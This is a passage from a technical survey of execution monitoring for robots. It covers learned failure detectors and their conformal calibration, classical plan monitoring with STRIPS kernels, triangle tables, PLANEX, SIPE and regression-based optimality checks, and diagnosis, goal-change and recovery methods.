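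The training data for this network gave only the outcome of each run. A failed run usually begins well, so labeling all of it as failure teaches the network that many normal actions are bad. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the network so that the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest score in a successful run by a set margin. The method then finds the step where the failed run's score jumps most, treats this as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after it above the average before it. With the OpenVLA policy, this improved the detector's accuracy by 19.4 percentage points over labeling every step with the run's outcome.

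*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) first trained its detector on signs of trouble in the actions, such as contradictory plans, a frozen arm or wild swings. People then marked the moment of failure in only the 15% of training runs about which the detector was least certain. For a policy named π0, the signs alone did worse than guessing, probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same smooth, consistent grasp that misses.

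*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes STAC, a detector that looks for contradictions between a policy's successive plans. The policy plans a sequence of actions, executes the first few and then plans again, so successive plans overlap. If one plan passes an obstacle on the left and the next passes it on the right, the robot may hit it. But a policy may choose at random among several good options, so two sampled plans can differ harmlessly. STAC therefore samples a batch of plans each time and measures the statistical distance between successive batches where they overlap. It adds up these distances over the run, so even slight jitter will eventually cross the detection threshold if it persists.

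A robot can also be consistently wrong. In tests where the robot mostly stalled or drifted away from its task, STAC detected only 44% of the failures. Agia paired it with a vision-language model that assessed the robot's progress from video, and together they detected 93%, with a 7% increase in false alarms. When a real robot pushed a chair, STAC detected 8 of 10 failures, the vision-language model detected 9, and the pair detected all 10 with one false alarm in 10 successful runs. The vision-language model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable when a robot has stalled but too slow to prevent an imminent collision.

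### When prediction error is a poor score

A learned world model can supply the missing prediction. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai et al., 2026) trains one on successful demonstrations of four surgical tasks, such as picking up a needle. The model uses recent images and the robot's commands to predict a compressed version of the camera image four steps later. The tests covered 320 failed and 80 successful runs, some simulated and some on a real surgical robot.

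The obvious way to score a discrepancy is the residual, the distance between the observed image and the predicted one. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the residual caught only 19.7% of failures and raised false alarms on 7.5% of successful runs. Several outcomes may be normal, but the residual measures the distance to only one of them.

Huang and colleagues got a much better score from the same model, which they had trained to turn random noise into plausible images. When they ran it backwards from the observed image, normal outcomes led back to typical noise and abnormal ones led to noise far from the center of the distribution. A score based on this difference caught 95.6% of failures, with false alarms on 2.5% of successful runs. It accounts for normal variation in images, as dividing by the standard deviation does for the force sensor, where a residual of −2 newtons is alarming only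 if the noise is small.

On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay was 0.07 seconds when simulated blood covered the camera and 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unusual position. The camera's position mattered as much as the score. With a fixed camera overlooking the workspace, the same method caught only 46.2% of failures, probably because the signs of failure were close to the tip of the instrument. According to the paper, simple faults may not need a learned monitor. For example, a dedicated check could detect a frozen camera.

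They also compared their method with adapted parts of FIPER, a detector by Römer, Kobras and colleagues that combines two signals. One measures how unfamiliar an observation is, and the other how widely the policy's sampled actions spread. Used separately, the first caught 42.2% of failures from the wrist camera and the second 29.4%.

### Setting the threshold with 19 successful runs

Most of these detectors set their thresholds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that requires no assumption about the shape of the score's distribution. The designer collects N successful runs, records the highest score in each, and chooses a target false-alarm rate α. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these maxima, where

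k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

Huang and colleagues used 19 successful runs for each task and a target of 5%. This gives k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima.

The method has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a new successful run if that run comes from the same task, policy and conditions as the other 19. Nothing then distinguishes the 20 runs in advance (statisticians call them exchangeable), so each is equally likely to have the highest maximum. The new run causes a false alarm only if its maximum is the highest, which has a probability of 1 in 20.

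With 18 runs, the formula sets the threshold at the 19th smallest of 18 numbers, which doesn't exist, so no finite threshold can guarantee the 5% rate. With 99 runs, the threshold is the 95th smallest number, so one extreme run no longer determines it.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of runs the designer might have collected. With a particular set of 19, the true false-alarm rate may be higher. The chance that it exceeds 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, and the chance that it exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. With 99 runs, the chance of exceeding 10% falls to about 2.5%.

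Some detectors change their threshold during a run, because scores may rise or fall as a normal task proceeds. In *SAFE*, the threshold at each time step is the average score of successful runs at that step plus a margin. Lee and Har (2026) preferred a constant threshold in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They argued that a robot may work faster or slower in new conditions, so the same time step no longer matches the same stage of the task. When Huang and colleagues tried a changing threshold, their detector raised no false alarms but caught 87.5% of failures instead of 95.6%.

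### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only false alarms on successful runs, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. To guarantee that a monitor catches failures, the designer would also need to calibrate it on failed runs, as Agia notes.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, calibrated their detector on both. They used a method called Learn then Test, which looks for thresholds that meet two targets with 90% confidence: a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught by the time they begin. If it finds none, it abstains. In 14 simulated experiments, it abstained 4 to 7 times, depending on the targets. Whenever it supplied a threshold, both targets held on new runs of the tasks used for calibration.

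In the same experiments, a standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm target only 57% to 71% of the time. This is consistent with the conformal guarantee, which holds only on average across calibration sets. With 19 calibration runs, for instance, the true rate stays within a 5% target in about 62% of cases. An engineer who can calibrate only once may still prefer a method that gives confidence in the particular threshold it returns.

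Neither method's guarantee covers tasks not used for calibration. On such tasks, the conformal thresholds met the false-alarm target in at most 21% of experiments, while Learn then Test met it in 40% to 86% of the cases where it supplied a threshold. These percentages are rough because there were so few experiments.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Researchers report accuracy in several ways. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that trigger no alarm, so a monitor that always or never raises an alarm gets 50%. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on a fixed threshold. It is the probability, here in percent, that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. Podolinsky and colleagues use a stricter version that counts a failure as caught only if the alarm comes by the time the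 failure begins, and that ignores thresholds with false-alarm rates above 40%. The table compares the detector's results on tasks it was trained on with its results on other tasks. The rows use different tests, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Detector and test | Measure | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, average of four simulated tests | AUROC | 81.4 | 78.0 |
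| Park and colleagues, OpenVLA policy | Balanced accuracy | 85.2% | 83.4% |
| Park and colleagues, π0.5 policy on a different set of tasks | Balanced accuracy | 85.6% | 71.3% |
| Ma and colleagues, π0 policy | AUROC for single time steps | 95.3 | 90.5 |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, tasks that need a new skill | Early-detection score | 67.8 | 39.0 |

The drop ranges from small to severe across tests. It is largest in the last row, where the robot had to use a kind of movement missing from the detector's training data and the alarm had to come in time to prevent the failure. A detector may recognize a failed run fairly well on a new task but give little warning before the failure.

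The balanced accuracies come from thresholds that allow many false alarms. Park and colleagues averaged their results over target false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, so the monitor could interrupt up to a quarter of the runs that were going well. A stricter target produces fewer interruptions but later alarms. Their detector was more accurate than a small vision-language model that judged the video directly (84.3% against 71.2%), and it took a thousandth of a second per step, compared with 2.3 seconds.

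Detector rankings also depend on who does the testing. Ma and colleagues found that their own detector clearly beat the one from *SAFE* on the π0 policy. But the *SAFE* detector did better in most of the simulated tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, which rewarded early alarms.

### When the conditions change

A threshold can fail even if the task stays the same. New lighting, clutter or a reworded instruction may raise the scores of successful runs, which are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) prepared for this in *SAFECAST* by adding distracting objects, paraphrasing the instructions, running the policy again, and using these runs to train and calibrate the detector.

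They measured the result with the F1 score, which is high only if the monitor catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. In simulation with the π0 policy, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.75. On a real robot with the same policy, it rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but a monitor that declared every run a failure would have scored 0.73 because failures were common. They acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee and could still fail under changes unlike the ones they rehearsed.

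Lee and Har looked for a score that would hold up better in new conditions. They made four copies of the policy with small random changes to its weights and measured how much the copies and the original disagreed about the next actions. The idea is that training has determined the policy's behavior in familiar situations, so small changes to the weights should have little effect there. They set the threshold in normal conditions and kept it for 12 sets of altered tasks, in which objects had moved or the scene looked different. On average, balanced accuracy was 76% and the alarm came 56% of the way through a failed run.

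Measuring how unfamiliar the camera images are is not a reliable way to detect failure. It worked best in one of Lee and Har's experiments, in which a real robot trained on a green cup had to pick up a black one. But in Agia's simulated test with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the policy closed 41% of the boxes, and three detectors based on unfamiliarity raised an alarm on every one of these successful runs. STAC raised an alarm on 7% of them. The boxes were different from those the model had experienced, but in these runs the difference didn't affect whether the robot could close them.

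## Deciding whether a discrepancy matters to the plan

Most changes in the world make no difference to a robot's task, so a robot that replanned after every change would spend much of its time planning. A robot with an explicit plan can instead work out which facts the remaining steps depend on and ignore changes to other facts.

### Working backwards from the goal

Suppose a robot plans to go to A, pick up a box and go to B, and its goal is to be at B holding the box. STRIPS, the planner used on Shakey, described each action by its preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. Picking up the box requires the robot and the box to be at A, adds "holding the box" and deletes "box at A". Going somewhere has no preconditions in this example, adds the robot's new location and deletes the old one.

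Goal regression works out what must hold before an action if the goal is to hold after it. For a set of required facts G and an action a, the rule is

facts needed before a = (G without the facts that a adds) + the preconditions of a.

If the action a deletes a fact in G, the regression fails, because no earlier state could make all of G true after a. The planner applies the rule to the last step of the plan, then to the result and the step before, and so on back to the start.

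In the example, going to B puts the robot at B, so the only fact needed before that step is "holding the box". Picking up the box makes this fact true but requires the robot and the box to be at A. Going to A puts the robot there, so the only fact needed before that step is "box at A". The table lists the four resulting sets of facts, which the Shakey researchers called kernels.

| Kernel | What must hold | Action to take |
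|---|---|---|
| 4 | Holding the box, robot at B | None (goal reached) |
| 3 | Holding the box | Go to B |
| 2 | Robot at A, box at A | Pick up the box |
| 1 | Box at A | Go to A |

A fact that isn't in a kernel can change without invalidating the steps that follow. For example, no kernel includes the position of a chair in the corridor, and kernel 1 doesn't include the robot's starting point because the robot can drive to A from anywhere.

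The facts are either true or false, so their definitions have to include any tolerance for small errors. For example, the designer could define "box at A" as "within three centimeters of the expected spot" so that the robot ignores a box that is two centimeters out of place.

### Triangle tables

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, stored each plan in a "triangle table", from which a program could read the kernels. This is the table for the box plan:

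| Step | From the starting state | From "go to A" | From "pick up" | From "go to B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Go to A | | | | |
| 2. Pick up the box | **Box at A** | **Robot at A** | | |
| 3. Go to B | | Robot at A | Holding the box | |
| 4. Goal | | | **Holding the box** | **Robot at B** |

Each row shows facts that are still true when its step begins, sorted by where they came from. Bold marks the facts the step needs. "Robot at A" is missing from the last row because going to B deletes it.

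A kernel contains the bold facts in its row and all the rows below, but only those supplied by the starting state or by steps before that row. For kernel 3, these are the bold facts in rows 3 and 4 of the first three columns of facts, and the only one is "holding the box". "Robot at B" is also bold, but the robot does not need it yet because step 3 will supply it.

Fritz pointed out that a kernel is exactly the regression of the goal through the remaining steps, a connection the 1972 paper does not mention. STRIPS planned backwards from the goal, so it produced the kernels without extra computation. Recognizing kernels as regression made the method available to other planners, including those that search forwards from the current state. A recent article with the same title as the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describes using regression to learn policies that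 outperform the best existing planners.

### Three runs of the PLANEX loop

After each action, PLANEX checks the kernels from the highest number down and takes the action for the first one that holds. If the goal kernel holds, it stops. If no kernel holds, it calls STRIPS to make a new plan. Fikes and colleagues thought replanning after every step would take too long. In their tests, STRIPS took 2 to 12 minutes to find plans of four to seven actions without reusing earlier plans.

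Suppose the robot starts away from A with empty hands, and nothing goes wrong. Kernels 4 and 3 fail because the robot isn't holding the box, and kernel 2 fails because it isn't at A. Kernel 1 holds, so the robot goes to A. On the next check kernel 2 holds, so the robot picks up the box. Then kernel 3 holds, and the robot goes to B, where kernel 4 holds and PLANEX stops.

In the second run, a colleague hands the robot the box before it sets off. Kernel 4 fails because the robot isn't at B, but kernel 3 holds, so the robot skips two steps and goes straight to B without replanning. If it had already been at B, PLANEX would have stopped at once.

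In the third run, the robot picks up the box at A, drops it in the corridor and arrives at B with an empty gripper. Kernels 4 and 3 require it to be holding the box, and kernels 2 and 1 require the box to be at A. None holds, so PLANEX calls STRIPS. The new plan can be short, because kernel 3 of the old plan holds again once the robot has gone back to the corridor and picked up the box. Fikes and colleagues found that a few actions leading back to the original plan were typically enough. If the box had slipped from the gripper at A, kernel 2 would have held, and the robot would have picked it up again without a new plan.

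PLANEX could also substitute one object for another, because it stored a general version of each plan with variables for doors, rooms and boxes. Suppose a robot has to go through a second room into a third but finds the door between them locked. PLANEX may be able to repeat the first part of the plan with different rooms, so that the robot goes from the second room into a fourth and then into the third.

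Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, proved that a generalized version of this loop takes a step only if the plan from that step onward is valid, and that it always chooses the latest such step. De Giacomo and colleagues' 1998 monitor tests whether a discrepancy matters by simulating the rest of the robot's program each time it finds one, whereas a monitor that uses regression does most of its computation before the robot moves.

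### When the loop never ends

The proof assumes that the model of each action is correct. Suppose the gripper is broken, but in the model, picking up the box still results in holding it. The robot closes its gripper at A and the box stays where it is. Kernel 2 still holds, so PLANEX repeats the action, and because nothing ever changes, the robot keeps trying forever. Fritz identified this weakness, which also kept the soccer robot kicking with a blown fuse.

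A kernel describes only the current state, so it doesn't record how often an action has failed. A simple counter would help. If a working gripper succeeds 80% of the time and its failures are independent, the chance of four misses in a row is only 0.16%. A robot that stopped after four misses in a row would therefore seldom give up on a working gripper, though it would still have to find out what was wrong.

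### Recorded purposes in SIPE and IPEM

When no kernel holds, PLANEX detects that the plan has failed, but it has no record of which part to change. SIPE, the planner in Wilkins (1984), *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, keeps this record by linking each condition to the later step that depends on it. The condition must stay true until the robot has carried out that step. In the box plan, the pickup depends on "robot at A" and the goal depends on "holding the box". If someone pushes the robot away from A after the pickup, SIPE doesn't need to repair the plan.

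The links also cover conditions that were true from the start. If a door on the route is already open, the planner adds no action to open it but still records that the plan depends on the door being open. If the door closes, SIPE turns that condition into a new goal, and the planner adds a step to open the door.

SIPE treats some other conditions as outside its control. For example, a plan might depend on an elevator being in service. If the elevator breaks down, SIPE discards the part of the plan that depends on it and looks for another way to achieve the same purpose, perhaps a ramp, rather than planning to repair the elevator.

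SIPE works out the consequences of unexpected changes by inserting an imaginary "Mother Nature" action into the plan, with those changes as its effects. It then checks the plan for six kinds of problem, such as an action that did not achieve its purpose, or a condition that a later step needs but that has become false. It also looks for changes that make later steps unnecessary.

Wilkins assumed that the reported changes were correct and that nothing else had gone wrong. If SIPE received a report that block A was no longer on block B, it inferred that B was clear without checking whether B had also moved. SIPE also had no check for repeating the same repair forever, though Wilkins thought simple checks would be easy to add.

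IPEM, which Ambros-Ingerson and Steel introduced in 1988, went further in combining planning with monitoring. As Fritz describes it, IPEM treats an unmet precondition as a flaw in the plan, whether it is left over from planning or results from an unexpected event during execution. A set of rules matches each kind of flaw with a fix, so the same process builds the plan and repairs it. Fritz's main criticism was that the paper does not explain how to detect the flaws efficiently.

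### Plans that leave the order open

A triangle table describes a single sequence of actions, which can make a plan look more fragile than it is. Suppose a robot has to turn off a lamp, close a window and lock a door. It can do these in any order, but its planner has listed them in this one. Before the robot starts, someone closes the window. Kernel 1 fails because it requires the window to be open, and the later kernels fail because the lamp is still on. PLANEX would replan, although the robot only has to skip closing the window.

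A partial-order plan avoids this by specifying only the orderings that matter. *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2011) calls such a plan viable if the agent can still complete at least one of its permitted orders from some point onward. In the example, the robot can complete the order "window, lamp, door" from its second step, so it turns off the lamp.

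Three independent tasks, each done or not done, have eight possible states. The fixed sequence covers four, including the finished one, and the partial-order plan covers all eight. With ten tasks, the sequence covers 11 of 1,024 states.

Muise and colleagues' algorithm regresses the goal by removing one possible last action at a time and sharing the results between orders that have the same actions left. Regressing through every permitted order separately would take too long, because ten independent actions have more than 3.6 million orders. The algorithm then compiles the conditions into a decision diagram, which tests one fact after another until it reaches an action. If several conditions hold, the diagram leads to an action that leaves the fewest steps to the goal.

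The researchers compared this with checking the kernels of a sequential plan one by one. On problems from planning competitions, the partial-order monitor could continue in up to 2.5 times as many states, although the count included some states that could never occur. The decision diagram also saved time by itself. Even when they compiled a plan with only one permitted order, it found the next action 2 to 17 times faster, though this sometimes saved only milliseconds.

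The gains were much larger in problems designed to show the method's strengths. In one, a randomly chosen fact became false at every step. The partial-order monitor always reached the goal, while the sequential monitor's success rate approached zero as the plans grew longer. However, the sequential monitor was using an unfavorable order supplied by a standard planner, and one other order would have succeeded every time. The partial-order monitor has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know that order in advance.

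This flexibility requires memory, because a plan with k independent actions has 2ᵏ − 1 separate conditions. At k = 15 there are 32,767, and Muise and colleagues found that the number became unwieldy beyond that point.

### Changes while planning is still under way

The world can also change before the plan is finished, since planning a vacation or a large military operation may take days. In *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998) had their planner record the facts behind each of its choices and monitor those facts as it continued to plan.

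Some of these monitors concern the plan under construction. Suppose the goal is to make a river impassable, and the planner has decided to destroy every bridge that troops could use. The planner watches for changes in the set of usable bridges. If someone reports another bridge, it adds a goal to destroy that bridge. If a bridge becomes unusable for some other reason, it removes the steps for destroying that bridge.

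Other monitors concern options that the planner rejected. For example, the planner may have chosen to land a helicopter in Pittsburgh because Washington, the preferred site, was foggy. The weather in Washington doesn't affect whether the Pittsburgh plan will work, so it would not appear in any kernel. But if the fog clears, it may be worth revisiting the choice of landing site.

Veloso and colleagues tested the idea on artificial problems with solutions of up to 30 steps. In one test, a shorter solution became available during planning. The planner with monitors switched to it and finished sooner, although it saved less time if the change came late. In another test, a change removed a condition that the planner could not restore. The planner with monitors switched to a working alternative, while the one without them produced plans that could not work.

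The researchers had not yet settled how the planner should decide whether to respond to a change. Fritz also objected that their planner ranks an alternative before exploring it and judges it only by its actions, although the states along the way may matter too. Clear skies over Washington make the original option possible, but it may no longer be the better one.

### Checking that the plan is still the best

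Fritz and McIlraith developed a test for whether a discrepancy matters to the plan in their 2007 paper. They were partly motivated by robot soccer, where a robot observes the field about ten times a second and must decide each time whether to replan. Their method stores information from the original search for a plan, so the monitor can compare the current plan with its alternatives without repeating the search.

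The planner uses A* search, which repeatedly extends the partial plan with the lowest value by one action. A plan's value is its cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost, which must never exceed the true remaining cost. When a complete plan has the lowest value, the planner can stop, because no other partial plan can be completed at a total cost below its present value.

Fritz and McIlraith's planner keeps the unfinished alternatives. It also keeps the actions it found impossible, since a change in the world may make them possible. For each one, regression produces a formula that gives its value in terms of facts about the current state. When a discrepancy occurs, a monitoring algorithm, monoplex, first checks that the plan is still valid, then recalculates only the formulas that contain a changed fact. The agent replans if an alternative that is now possible has a lower value than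 the current plan, and otherwise continues with the current plan.

In their example, an agent buys goods at one of several markets and takes them to a depot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent starts at the depot and needs 6 items. Market 1 costs 5 to reach and sells items at 5 each, so the round trip costs 10 + 6 × 5 = 40. Market 2 costs 15 to reach and sells items at 3 each, for a total of 48. Market 3 costs 47 to reach, so the planner stopped exploring that option before considering the price there. The agent chooses Market 1. The table shows what happens if the number of items needed changes before the agent sets out, ignoring any other partial plans.

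| Items needed | Market 1 (current plan) | Market 2 | Market 3, outward trip only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | 48 | 47 | Original plan |
| 7 | 45 | 51 | 47 | Continue |
| 8 | 50 | 54 | 47 | Replan, but Market 1 is still best |
| 12 | 70 | 66 | 47 | Replan and switch to Market 2 |

A price change at Market 3 would not trigger any recalculation, because that price appears in none of the formulas. In the third row, the trip to Market 3 looks cheaper than the current plan only because the planner never added the cost of the goods and the journey back, which would bring the total to at least 94. The monitor cannot calculate this total without more planning. It may therefore call for replanning when the current plan is still the best, but if the model is right, it lets a plan continue only when that plan is the best.

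Fritz and McIlraith tested the method on nine shopping problems of this kind. They solved each problem, then changed one fact at a time, either multiplying a number by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 or reversing a true-or-false fact. This produced 2,574 test cases.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Monitor confirmed that the plan was still the best | 1,785 |
| Plan had become invalid | 105 |
| Monitor called for replanning, and the plan was no longer the best | 344 |
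| Monitor called for replanning, but the plan was still the best | 340 |

Only 449 of the 2,574 changes, about one in six, justified a new plan. An agent using the monitor would have replanned 789 times, rather than after every change. In 545 cases, the change affected no relevant fact, so the monitor had nothing to recalculate.

On average, the check was 209 times faster than replanning, and it was slower in only 8 cases. In a second set of problems, on production scheduling, it was about 140 times faster. These figures leave out the replanning that follows when the check fails. The agent still has to replan in 31% of the shopping cases, so its total computing time there would fall by a factor of about three if all the replans took equally long.

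The savings in a real environment could be larger or smaller. The researchers changed only facts that were in the model, whereas a robot in a busy building would meet many more irrelevant changes. But it might also face several relevant changes at once, which the researchers did not test.

An agent that knows which facts are relevant also needs to sense less. In a workshop version of the paper, Fritz and McIlraith noted that an agent can limit its observations and diagnosis to the small part of the state that affects its plan. Once the robot has picked up the box at A, for example, it has to track its grip and location but no longer needs to look at the table. The robot still has to determine the relevant facts correctly, and the 2007 method assumes that a separate process has already estimated the current state.

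## Explaining a discrepancy and recovering from it

Once an agent knows that a discrepancy affects its plan, it has to choose a response. The table lists the main responses for the robot that has to pick up a box at A and take it to B.

| Response | Example | What the agent needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Grasp the box again after a miss | That the grasp failed by chance and could work next time |
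| Restore the expected state | Pick up the dropped box and continue to B | What has changed and how to undo it |
| Repair the plan | Go around a closed door and keep the other steps | Which steps depended on the changed fact |
| Replan | Make a new plan from the corridor | The current state and the real effects of its actions |
| Change the goal | Report a water leak before delivering the box | What the discrepancy threatens and which goal matters more |
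| Ask for help | Ask a colleague where the box is | Who is likely to know or be able to act |
| Stop | Park and wait | That stopping is safe and nothing else is likely to work |

An agent that could see the whole state and had a correct model would not need to know what caused a discrepancy. If the box is on the floor, the robot should pick it up, whether it slipped from the gripper or someone knocked it off the table. The cause matters if it reveals something the robot can't see, such as where a missing box has gone, or if the same thing could happen again. A robot that dropped the box because its gripper is weak will probably drop it a second time.

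### Restoring the expected state: the Golog monitor

The 1998 monitor of De Giacomo and colleagues needs to know only what has changed. It supervises programs written in Golog, a language that lets the programmer leave some choices open, such as which of several blocks to use. The programmer adds a test of the goal to the end of the program. The monitor then repeats this cycle:

1. The robot carries out one step of the program, which is either an action or a test.
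2. The monitor observes whether any exogenous actions have occurred.
3. If so, it simulates the rest of the program from the new state. If the program can still reach its goal, the robot continues.
4. If not, the monitor looks for the shortest sequence of actions after which the rest of the program would succeed. It tries every single action, then every pair, and so on. The robot carries out this sequence first and then resumes the program.

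In their example, a robot has to build a tower of lettered blocks that spells "Rome" or "Paris", while another agent maliciously moves blocks. There is no P block, so the robot starts on "Rome" and chooses an E block as the base. The other agent covers one of the two M blocks and one of the three O blocks. The simulation still succeeds with the uncovered blocks, so the robot continues.

The agent then puts an I on the second O and an R on the third. The robot can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, so the R covers the last O it could use, and the simulation fails. The monitor finds that a single action, putting the R on the table, would be enough. The robot does this and resumes building. It leaves the other misplaced blocks alone, because the monitor restores only as much of the expected state as the program needs.

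This search is simple but can become slow. If ten blocks have nothing on top, there are 90 ways to put one of them on another, and hundreds of thousands of sequences of three such moves.

The shortest correction to the existing program may also be longer than necessary. Later in the example, the robot has chosen an O for the tower, and the agent buries it under an A and two R blocks. The monitor has the robot remove all three. The robot could free either of the other two O blocks in a single move, since each has only an I on top, but the rest of the program already refers to the buried block. Soutchanski's *High-level Robot Programming and Program Execution* extends the monitor so that the robot can plan its way back to an earlier choice in the program and choose differently, which here would mean using another O.

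The 1998 monitor assumes that exogenous actions cause all discrepancies and that the robot observes every such action. De Giacomo and colleagues knew that this was open to objection, because an agent doesn't see Fido eat the sandwich, only that the sandwich is no longer on the table. They replied that a robot can infer actions from changed facts. For each fact the robot can sense, the designer adds a fictitious action that changes only that fact. When an observation contradicts the model, the monitor proceeds as if the matching fictitious action had occurred.

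This makes the monitor usable with ordinary sensors, but it doesn't explain the discrepancy. The inferred action records that the sandwich has left the table, but not where it went. It also doesn't help with faults in the robot. The monitor would treat each failure of a broken gripper as though someone had put the block back, so the robot could get stuck like the soccer robot.

### Diagnosing a failed delivery

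*Intelligent Execution Monitoring in Dynamic Environments* (Fichtner, Großmann and Thielscher, 2003) added a step in which the robot looks for an explanation before it recovers. The robot carried items between offices and could not sense what was in its tray. In one demonstration, Axel gave it two books, one for Steffen and one for Sylvia. The robot went to Steffen first and then to Sylvia, who did not accept the delivery.

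Two explanations for Sylvia's missing book were consistent with the robot's history. If the book had fallen out on the way, the robot would have to search its route or tell Axel. If Steffen had taken it by mistake, the robot would have to go back to him and exchange the books. Offering Sylvia the delivery again would not help in either case.

To find such explanations, the robot uses two kinds of precondition. Normal preconditions must hold before it plans an action. For a delivery, it must be carrying the item and be in the recipient's office. Abnormal conditions, such as a lost item or a recipient nobody can find, would make the action fail, but the robot assumes they are absent unless it has evidence of them. McCarthy thought people make this kind of assumption about a rowboat. When an action fails, the robot searches its history for abnormal conditions that would explain the failure.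 It picks the one ranked highest in the designer's order of preference, which can include "inexplicable failure" in last place for cases in which nothing else fits.

The robot preferred the explanation that Steffen had taken the wrong book, since both books had been in the tray at the time. It went back, exchanged the books and delivered the right one to Sylvia. The diagnosis also showed that the delivery to Steffen, which the robot had counted as a success, had failed. A recovery routine that considered only the current action would have missed that failure.

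Earlier in the same run, an obstacle had blocked the robot's way to a door. The robot recorded that it could not reach the door and planned a new route along the corridor. It timestamped this record so that it would later discard the record and consider the door again. Otherwise, one temporary obstacle could rule out a route permanently.

Fichtner and colleagues acknowledge that the order of preference involves a good deal of speculation. They suggest that a robot could instead test the possible explanations with further observations, so it wouldn't have to be very confident in its first guess. As an invented example, suppose asking Steffen takes 2 minutes, searching the route takes 10, and the book is certainly in one of the two places. If Steffen has it with probability p, asking him first takes an average of 2 + 10(1 − p) minutes, while searching first takes 10 + 2p. Asking first is quicker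 whenever p is more than one in six, so it can be better to check the less likely explanation first.

The researchers ran their scenarios several times in their own offices, and the robot completed its deliveries. These runs show that the method can work, but not how often a fixed order of preference would send a robot to the wrong place.

### Changing the goal

Replanning keeps the goal fixed, whereas in goal-driven autonomy a discrepancy can lead the agent to adopt a different goal. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced this approach with an agent named ARTUE. When ARTUE detects a discrepancy, it looks for an explanation, forms new goals and decides which goal to pursue first. In one scenario, it is transporting cargo when a severe storm begins, and it takes on the goals of finding shelter and rescuing people from a sinking ship.

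In *Self Monitoring Goal Driven Autonomy Agents*, Dannenhauer gives the example of a naval convoy delivering equipment when an escort vessel detects an unknown contact. The convoy could abort the mission and return to port, or it could wait while the escorts identify the contact. The contact may not affect any precondition of the plan, so a monitor that checks only those preconditions could let the convoy sail on. The discrepancy matters because the ships should not come under attack, a requirement the plan leaves unstated. Sending the escorts makes diagnosis a goal, and the convoy can resume its journey if the contact turns out to be a fishing boat.

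Different explanations of a discrepancy may require different goals. *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents* (Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox, 2019) describes an agent that suddenly loses health while collecting wood in the video game Minecraft. Either a skeleton archer has shot it or it has set off an arrow trap. The agent forms two goals, one to get rid of the archer and one to get rid of the trap, and starts with one. It keeps watching for evidence about both explanations. If it learns that there is no archer, it drops that goal and turns to the trap.

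In *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, McKenney and Ruml (2023) argue that an agent does not need a separate component for choosing goals, because a planner that minimizes penalties should change its behavior when circumstances change. They tested this in a simulation where a Navy ship protects four cargo ships from up to three hidden submarines. The penalty is 1 point for moving, 20 for damage to a cargo ship and 80 for its destruction. Before each move, the planner samples possible states of the world, including where the submarines might be. It plans ahead in each one and takes the action with the lowest average penalty.

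The ship began to patrol, although nobody had given it that goal. It performed better than ships that followed fixed patrol routes or reacted to attacks, and worse only than a planner that knew where the submarines were. However, McKenney and Ruml did not run ARTUE in their simulation, so the experiment doesn't show which approach is better. Molineaux and colleagues had found that ARTUE did worse without its goal component. McKenney and Ruml reply that other systems may not need such a component, just as engines with fuel injection don't need the carburetor that other engines can't run without.

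Both approaches rely on people to set priorities. ARTUE's designers wrote rules that turn explanations into goals, and they fixed the urgency of each goal. With a cost-minimizing planner, the designer has to assign a number to how bad each outcome is. For the convoy, that would mean weighing a late delivery against the loss of a ship. The planner can then make trade-offs that nobody wrote a rule for, but it will ignore any harm that has not been given a number.

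### Recovery for learned robot policies

A vision-language-action policy usually has no explicit plan that can be repaired, and it works best in situations similar to its training demonstrations. Many recovery methods therefore try to return the robot or the objects around it to a state like those in the demonstrations.

*FLARE* (Zhao, Tang et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. If the robot misses a cup, the cup is still where the policy can grasp it, but the arm is in an unfamiliar position for that stage of the task, so the robot needs to retry. If the robot knocks the cup over, the policy's training doesn't cover the situation, and the robot first has to reset the cup.

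To enable retries, the researchers altered the demonstrations by moving the arm to a random position between steps and then returning it to where the next step starts. They trained the policy on the return movements but not on the random ones. The policy learned to track progress by the state of the objects rather than the position of the arm. Relying on arm position could lead it to "place" an object it had never picked up.

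To develop reset skills, the researchers let the robot fail many times and had Gemini 2.5 Pro identify from video which objects needed resetting. People then demonstrated 20 recoveries for each object, which the researchers expanded to 500 by varying the scene and the arm's position. During a task, a multimodal model monitors the robot and switches it to a reset skill when necessary.

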